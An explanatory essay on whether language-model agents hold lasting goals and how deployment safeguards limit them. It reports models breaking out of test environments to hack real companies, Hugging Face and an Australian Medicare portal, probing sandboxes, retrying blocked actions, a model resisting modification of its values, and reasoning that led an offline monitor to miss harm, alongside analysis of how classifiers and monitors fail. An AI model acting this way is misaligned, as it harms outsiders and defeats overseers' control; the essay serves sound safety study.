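Before asking how long a goal lasts, it helps to know whether a model pursues one at all. A poor result doesn't settle this, because the model may have tried hard and lacked the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

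goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure a block as often as it liked, with a random error each time. Suppose, using invented figures that fit the set-up, that random choices give towers of 15 cm on average and that a model measuring as carefully as it can would reach 17.4 cm. If the model's towers actually average 16.6 cm, it scores 1.6 / 2.4, or about 0.67. To estimate R*, the researchers tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to find the height of one block.

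"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which did not fully use their abilities. In tests that involved measuring blocks, every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

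This fits poorly with the view of a language model as a relentless optimiser. It also fits poorly with the claim that models only continue text, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and similarly on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. How hard a model tries therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks involving blocks. Since the researchers measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, the result is compatible with both role play and borrowed goals. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the study left out models trained to reason at length because they often invented the environment's replies.

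*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent kept pursuing its apparent goal when its surroundings changed. The agent did so when the changes left the task equally hard, but cues that only resembled a goal could distract it.

### How long an assigned goal lasts

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep a goal under pressure. They had a model manage a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one quarter of trading. The model then received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal without ordering it to switch.

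The researchers measured drift as the drop, under pressure, in the proportion of its money that the agent put into the right stocks. A drop from 80% to 60% was a drift of 0.2. When the instructions merely stated the goal, drift across four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other.

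In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, although it was slightly slow to sell its old shares in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that copying the pattern of their own recent behaviour causes more of the agents' drift than losing sight of a distant instruction. But most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

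These results are stronger than the claim about borrowed goals requires, because in the weaker models the goal didn't last even until the end of the run.

That finding is now out of date. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal, with the full record of its decisions in the context window. Several continued the older model's drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings tested.

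In another experiment, researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Without that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, and so did Qwen3-235B. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether these models missed the change or gave more weight to what they had been doing.

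Either way, the aim persisted after the instruction that created it was gone. This counts against the assumption that an aim disappears with its prompt, but not against the broader point that aims are held in the context window. The context window still contained the record of 15 profitable quarters, which had the effect of an instruction even though nobody had written it as one.

### Whether a model's preferences fit together

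Models might bring goals of their own to a task, in addition to those they get from the prompt. The most prominent evidence for this comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They drew up 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked each model which one it would prefer.

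From the answers they calculated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. Because models do not always answer the same way, each outcome x gets a mean utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a gap into a probability by means of the bell curve. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. If no set of numbers predicts the choices well, the preferences don't form a system.

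The numbers predicted large models' choices well, and better than they predicted small models' choices. The largest models' preferences formed loops, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1% of cases. Some of the preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

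Nobody had put these preferences in the prompt, so they are evidence against the claim that a model's goals come from its prompt. They are weaker evidence against the role-play account, because the assistant that a model usually plays could have stable preferences as part of the role.

Researchers disagree about whether the preferences are consistent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They tested whether the answers could come from a single ranking with uniform random noise. Under such a ranking, a model that picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain. For example, GPT-OSS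 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and that each answer comes from one of them. On the runaway-car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings and Gemma 4 31B only one. Such a mixture looks much like a set of different characters. But OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings to compare the populations of American cities, a question with right answers, so the extra rankings may reflect patchy knowledge as well as competing values.

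The result is weaker evidence against *Utility Engineering* than it first appears. Mazeika's model lets the noise differ between outcomes, so a single ranking can produce choices that break the 70% rule. For example, a language model might narrowly prefer an outcome it is very unsure about to two others, even though it prefers one of those two to the other nearly every time. Full loops like the one with the athlete are harder to explain this way. Chawla's models are also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found the greatest consistency in large ones. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) also reports large inconsistencies in six models, but those models were estimating what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, not stating their own preferences.

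A model could also have consistent preferences that don't affect how it acts. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models something they had said they wanted. They first repeated the questions about pairs of outcomes with seven models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize.

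Work done for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because simply telling them to do well raised the figure to 76.8%. A prize did affect the work when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The work then got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no prize attached.

This result is the best evidence against reading the rankings as goals. Someone who prefers Japanese lives to American ones but won't do anything to help either has an opinion, but hardly a goal. However, the experiment measures only the quality of writing, and a preference might still determine which of two actions a model chooses. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models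 gave their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

### Whether errors look like a plan

A hidden goal should leave traces in a model's mistakes. If an agent secretly wanted something else, it would tend to go wrong in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such a pattern by splitting errors into two parts. Bias is how far the average result lies from the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their own average. The average squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, and incoherence is the share of it that comes from variance:

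incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an owner asks four agents to order 10 boxes of paper, four times each.

| Agent | Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| C | 10, 10, 14, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| D | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B make equally large errors, but only A behaves as if it wanted 14 boxes. D is far more accurate than A but also more incoherent, so incoherence does not measure how bad an agent is.

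Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety, usually posing each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were at least as incoherent as the smaller models' errors, though that trend was noisy.

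The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Making the models bigger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. From all this, Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

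The finding supports the view that models have no hidden lasting goal, but for a single yes-or-no outcome, the measure counts any rare failure as mostly incoherent, even if the agent planned every step of it. If an agent breaks into a server in 5% of its runs, with a break-in scored as 1 and its absence (the target) as 0, the average score is 0.05. Squared bias is then 0.0025, variance is 0.0475 and incoherence is 95%. In general, if the outcome goes wrong with probability p, incoherence is 1 − p. The result is less automatic over many questions, because a model may get some of them wrong every time. Still, incoherence between runs is weak evidence of how purposeful an agent is within one.

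Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their tasks had clear targets, and they believe the training objectives roughly matched what people wanted. They worry that if an objective leaves out something important, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

### How an aim can outlast the prompt

The main reply to the claim that goals end with the run is that developers are working to make them last. Van Duijn and colleagues list three broad ways to give an agent memory: training it further, using long context windows and compressing their contents, and explicitly managing stored information.

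The price-monitoring agent's memory might be a file of notes. Suppose one run ends with the note "Supplier blocks us after 1,000 queries, so spread them over several accounts." The next run starts with that advice in its context window and no record of anyone questioning it. After a few months, the file could contain a settled policy of evading other firms' limits that no owner ever chose. The takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues makes this plausible, since several models continued a course of action they had only read about. The comparison is loose because those models inherited a complete record rather than a short note.

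Unlike a human ambition, an aim stored this way is in a file, where the owner can read it and delete it. Memory is therefore a less serious objection than it may seem, provided that somebody reads the file.

Long runs have a similar effect even without a file. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, rates a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person. Menon and colleagues cite its finding that the length of task models complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR estimated that length at 16 hours or more for one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A goal that ends with the run is less reassuring when the run covers two days of a person's work, because the model has more time in which gathering access or avoiding interruption could help it reach that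 goal.

Memory and long runs are relevant only to the claim that a model's goals end with the run. They don't show that a model wants anything, and they are consistent with the role-play account, since a file of notes can help a model stay in character as easily as follow a plan.

Another reply is that a model's parameters are the same in every run, so any tendency that training has put into them will recur without any memory. Suppose training has left a model slightly too likely to harm a stranger in order to finish a task. Ten thousand separate runs will each start with that tendency, although none has any record of the others. Whether to call the tendency a goal depends partly on how the word is defined, but it does not come from the prompt.

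Arike and colleagues acknowledge that measuring drift from an assigned goal can't show how strong such tendencies are. They point to an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model sometimes tried to keep its values from being modified, though no prompt had told it to. If that behaviour is typical, some aims carry over from one prompt to the next. This result could still fit the role-play account if attachment to its values is part of the assistant's character, but the character would then have a lasting goal.

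## The case that the deployment setting limits what a model does

A tendency that recurs in every run does no harm by itself, because a language model produces text and other software has to turn that text into an email, a payment or a deleted file. The second reply to the worry is that people decide what an agent can access, so a model could gain an unexpected ability and still do nothing unexpected in the world.

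The best-known defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. For example, a phishing email may contain only a note about an urgent project deadline and a request to open an attachment. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer couldn't stop the model from writing such emails without also stopping it from writing ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

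That example concerns misuse, as does most of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also covers many accidents, "though less strongly". It is weaker there because an agent that causes harm unasked often has the context that a fraudster would hide from it. The price-monitoring agent, for example, had received warnings that the service was overloaded. In such cases the model may be better placed than any outside filter to notice the harm.

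Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), deals with unintended harm more directly. It distinguishes a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. They contrast this with the view that nobody can limit the power of a very capable system, which leaves alignment (getting the system to act as people intend) as the only protection.

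Safety engineers have long assessed other machines for the setting where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Researchers studying the most advanced AI models typically examine what a model could do in any application, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb. A language-model agent is harder to assess for its setting than a vehicle, because engineers can list the roads a vehicle will use but not everything an agent might find on the internet.

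Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to discover bad behaviour before it matters. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system with so little common sense would fail at minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one. This argument is convincing for faults that show up early and often, but less so for an agent that behaves well until a harmful shortcut becomes the easiest way to finish, since such an agent could pass every minor test. A company may also put a newer model into a harness it designed for a less able one.

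*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, objects to blanket statements on either side. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them requires case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor credit training with making models' output less harmful, so the disagreement is about how much to rely on it as a safeguard.

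### What each layer does

Many safeguards act after the model has written a request and before the harness carries it out.

Security engineers follow the principle of "least privilege", which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. The price-monitoring agent needs to read prices from a few services, but it doesn't need an email account or the company's passwords. The harness can also cap its queries at, say, a thousand an hour. Such a cap works whatever the model can do and whatever reasons it gives, so it protects against abilities that nobody foresaw. But the designers still have to foresee how an agent could cause harm.

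Classifiers are programs, often language models themselves, that read a request or proposed action and block it if it looks dangerous. Unlike a cap, a classifier has to recognise danger, so it tends to work best against the kinds of harm its developer anticipated.

Monitors track what an agent does over time. A million normal queries may together be abnormal, and a program that checks each one separately could easily miss this. A live monitor can stop a run, while an offline monitor checks the record later. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that judging an account by hundreds of its queries is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. The drawback is that the harm may already have happened by then.

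Organisations can also require a person to approve certain actions, or make actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when it crosses some threshold. Other people also have their own defences. The service that the price-monitoring agent overloads could refuse queries from any customer who sends too many. Narayanan and Kapoor see these external defences, which include better cybersecurity and stronger critical infrastructure, as the primary protection against misaligned AI.

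The earlier example of the agent that needs a dataset by tonight shows how safeguards could make up for missing concern. Asking the owner had a 30% chance of working, and breaking in had a 95% chance once the agent had learned to find security holes. If safeguards stop a share b of break-ins, the chance that breaking in works becomes

0.95 × (1 − b)

An agent that gives no weight to harm will prefer asking when this is below 0.30, which requires b to be above about 0.68. So safeguards that stop seven break-ins in ten would make asking the better plan even for such an agent, provided it knew about them. An agent that didn't know about them would try to break in and usually fail.

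This argument assumes that the agent tries only once. Suppose safeguards have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, regardless of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 10% for one attempt, 27% for three and 65% for ten. An agent that works all night has time for ten attempts, so a safeguard that only blocks actions is much weaker than one that ends the run or calls a person after a few blocks.

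### What happened with the safeguards off

Most of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened in tests where developers had deliberately removed safeguards, which supports the view that the deployment setting affects what a model does. Developers remove a classifier that blocks hacking, for example, because it would also block a test of how well a model can hack.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published an assessment of four incidents in which a model taking part in a cybersecurity exercise with a fictional target gained access to real systems instead. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Two others broke into accounts or systems belonging to outsiders, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that none of this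 would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and reported three incidents on July 30. Staff later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

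The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. This low rate is weak evidence of the models' restraint, because the scan found no sign of internet access in 98% of the transcripts, and a model that can't reach anybody outside has no opportunity to harm them. The rate was much higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026), the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs, or about 8%, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given internet access to Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

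The two rates come from different tasks and different mixtures of models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of internet access. Still, we would expect such a gap if opportunity matters a great deal. The gap also means that the overall rate can be low even if models have a substantial tendency to cause harm when they have the opportunity.

Anthropic also tested the cyber classifiers it normally uses to screen released models for hacking, and found that they would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Each classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of instructions, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When the researchers scored only the models' actions, every classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

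This is good evidence that a member of the public would struggle to get the released models to carry out such attacks. But the classifiers flagged many turns in which the models had not yet reached the internet and were still doing the exercise their testers had set. The classifiers were detecting hacking, whether or not it harmed an outsider, so they might not flag an agent that harmed people by some less recognisable means.

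Anthropic tried two other safeguards on the same three transcripts. One is the classifier that checks actions before Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, carries them out in "auto mode". The other is an offline monitor designed mainly to catch sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have caught the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not |
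| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

When auto mode blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic saw only simple variations and expects that auto mode would usually have stopped the model, though the company did not test this thoroughly. The internal model's figure may be low because its behaviour closely resembled a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

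The offline monitor's failure is more troubling because Mythos 5's reasoning made the monitor less likely to flag harmful actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

The case for using several layers of safeguards assumes that they fail at different times. If a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss one harmful action in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they miss the same actions, all three will miss one in ten, which is no better than a single layer. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation is likely to share some of the agent's mistakes.

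All these figures come from Anthropic, which chose the safeguards to test and used its own model to review the transcripts. Anthropic has an agreement with METR, an evaluation organisation, for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The investigators will have access to transcripts and to employees, whom Anthropic will permit to share confidential information.

### When the setting fails

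In the Anthropic incidents, the outer layer failed first. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left the connection open. The same outside firm had built all four exercises. MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026) summarises a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that a model from Meta also hacked a company during a test and altered its internal systems. Meta blamed its testing partner, Irregular, which said that the same configuration problem had exposed Anthropic's models to three organisations. A single mistake at a supplier can therefore remove a safeguard from several developers' models.

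OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during hacking tests with reduced safeguards in July 2026, the company's models compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the attack.

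Someone who trusts in settings can take these failures as evidence that better engineering would have kept real people out of reach, while someone worried about models can take them as evidence of what the models do when nothing else stops them. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the second view. It compares agents with people, who learn to behave through imitation and upbringing, with police and prisons for when those fail. It treats safeguards at deployment as the equivalent of the police, and asks why the first two levels failed so badly when OpenAI had switched off the third.

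Switching off the outside safeguards doesn't remove a model's training. In its first report on the incidents, Anthropic noted that its models had gone through their normal safety training, unlike the versions trained only to be helpful that developers sometimes use in tests. If that training had given the models enough regard for outsiders, the missing classifiers would have mattered much less. So the tests support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside safeguards are valuable, but they also give a reason to worry about models whose safeguards fail.

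An incident in Australia suggests that the danger is not confined to hacking exercises, in which a model has instructions to attack something. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending at the time. *Jest pierwszy znany przypadek ataku AI na instytucję rządową*, from the Polish technology site Geekweek, adds that this web research was the agent's task in OpenAI's internal test of its models' capabilities. The portal refused its requests at first, but the agent went on to open non-public files and, according to the Australian government, to save files on an internal server.

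Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything. Its task was one that a journalist or a civil servant might give it, and it took a forbidden route to the answer. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers. The company found that they had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that they had opened patients' records, so the damage seems to have been small. But the incident makes it hard to dismiss the other incidents as the result of telling a model to attack.

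The incident happened in a developer's test, not in a customer's office, so it is weaker evidence about products that people already use. Anthropic's simulations have a similar limit. The company gave eight models tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The share of runs in which a model tried to get out ranged from 0% for Claude Mythos 5.1 to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models generally tried less often. An impossible task creates an unusually strong incentive to break out, and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers set one by accident.

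The Medicare case also shows how slowly the later layers can work. OpenAI noticed the activity in August, about two months after it happened, during a wider review of its models' behaviour. It told the Australian authorities on September 10 through a general mailbox, where somebody read the message the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too. Monitoring after the fact can prevent a second incident only if the people who are warned act on it.

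### Why people loosen the settings

A safeguard that annoys people or costs money may not last, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 essay. If a person has to approve everything an agent does, much of the benefit of automation disappears. The person then either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI systems do larger tasks from end to end, although this makes the systems harder to understand and control.

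The temptation to give an agent more access grows as the agent gets better at its job. Suppose the price-monitoring agent has worked without trouble for six months. Its owner might let it negotiate with suppliers, which requires an email account, and later let it place orders, which requires a payment card. Each step is reasonable given the agent's record, but that record comes from a time when the agent could only read prices, so it is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with a card. If the owner has also installed newer models along the way, part of the record belongs to a different model.

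The setting can also change within a single run. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, said that OpenAI had wrongly relied on one assessment made at the start of a test. A long task can create new risks as it proceeds, so Alabi recommends deciding again after each change which tools the agent may use and whether it should continue. Anthropic's auto mode does part of this. A classifier checks each proposed action unless a rule already allows it, and after three consecutive refusals the system asks the user what to do. This takes less of the user's time than approving every action, but the user then depends on the classifier to catch the actions that matter.

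Narayanan and Kapoor expect commercial pressure to push mostly towards control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records or a laxer safety culture. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan adds that he expects a new ability to take decades to affect the economy because there are so many obstacles in between.

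The argument is strongest when the harm falls on the company or its customers. An agent that orders the wrong goods costs its owner money, so the owner has good reason to restrain it. But the people harmed by an indifferent agent are often strangers to its owner. The owner of the price-monitoring agent gets its prices on time while another firm's customers wait for a slow service. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how companies in mining, meatpacking and other industries competed by lowering safety standards while the harm fell on others, until regulation made the companies pay for it. Their account implies that the market can't be relied on to protect bystanders from agents unless the law holds someone responsible for the damage.

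In their 2026 essay, they argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also describe AI control as an unsolved problem that needs more than familiar security methods. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with growing abilities if companies and governments invest in research, turn existing methods into usable tools and change how organisations work. Their reply therefore depends on people maintaining the limits that the deployment setting places on a model.

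Some of that work began after the incidents. Anthropic has built live monitors that halt training and test runs when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also set requirements for outside firms that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular paused the exercises in question, and OpenAI promised to review how it sets up risky tests with other firms. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI also introduced a system for disclosing such behaviour and disclosed six more cases.

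The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in safeguards outside hacking tests, in conversations with contractors. Stricter rules at two American companies also don't bind anyone else. According to Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, researchers have found Chinese-made agents using security credentials without authorisation and trying to get past websites' defences against automated visitors. Joshua Joseph, the AI scientist whom the magazine interviewed, thinks that competition encourages developers to move fast at the expense of control. If an agent's owner has done so, bystanders are protected only by the defences of the systems that the agent reaches.

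## Whether abilities appear that nobody aimed at

A classifier that blocks hacking protects people only because somebody thought of hacking. Those who set an agent's limits need to know what it can do, and part of the worry about accidental abilities is that they won't. "By accident" can mean three things here:

1. Untargeted: nobody trained the model to have the ability.
2. Unforeseen: nobody predicted, before training, that the model would have it.
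3. Unnoticed: the model has it, but the people responsible for the model don't know.

An ability can be accidental in one sense and not in the others. A developer that trains a model on text from across the internet can be fairly sure that it will learn some Portuguese, even if nobody set out to teach it. Another developer might deliberately train a model to write software and still be surprised by how well it does.

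Developers can't easily leave out an ability they didn't target, because no specific part of training produced it. People have little time to prepare for an ability they didn't foresee. An ability nobody has noticed is probably the most dangerous, because nobody knows to restrict it.

### Sudden jumps in ability

The modern dispute began in 2022 with two papers. One, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), pointed out that developers could predict a model's loss but not its abilities. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It falls so regularly as developers add parameters, text and computing power that they can predict it well with a simple formula, called a scaling law.

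This regularity encourages companies to spend money on larger models, but they can't use it to predict what those models will be able to do. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with fewer than 6 billion parameters, got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Loss is likewise an average over every kind of text, and addition is a tiny part of that text.

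A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and called such abilities emergent.

One case shows that experts can misjudge how a model will gain an ability. In a test called Word in Context, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the problem, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change because it was larger, with 540 billion parameters.

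There is good evidence that some abilities were unforeseen. They were also largely untargeted. Wei and colleagues note that pre-training did not explicitly include the tasks. But few went unnoticed for long. For example, researchers discovered that GPT-3 could add because they had written a test of addition.

Ganguli and colleagues warn that a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of what it can do, because an ability appears only when someone gives the model the right input. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also found that language models became more usable as simple recommendation systems as they grew, with very little training data for that purpose. They also had models predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, to illustrate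 how a system could gain a harmful ability unnoticed, without anyone having built it for that use.

Prompting methods provide perhaps the clearest examples. Researchers found that large models solved more mathematics problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. The researchers changed only the prompt, so the models must already have had the ability. The method gave no advantage below roughly 100 billion parameters, so tests on smaller models would have been misleading.

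### What the choice of score can hide

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that emergent abilities might be a mirage. Many of the tests gave full marks for a perfect answer and none for a nearly perfect one, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap.

Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

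p¹⁰

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no progress until p reaches about 0.8, when the ability seems to appear, even though the number of correct tokens has risen steadily from the first row.

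GPT-3's improvement at addition looks less dramatic when measured per digit. If we assume, for simplicity, that every answer has three digits and that the model is equally likely to get each of them right, then scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. The climb is still steep, but anyone who had plotted it would have had some warning.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. On six tasks, they found that models' loss on the right answers fell as the models grew, even while their scores were no better than guessing. They didn't consider this conclusive, because they couldn't use the smoother curve to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply. They also observed jumps on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct.

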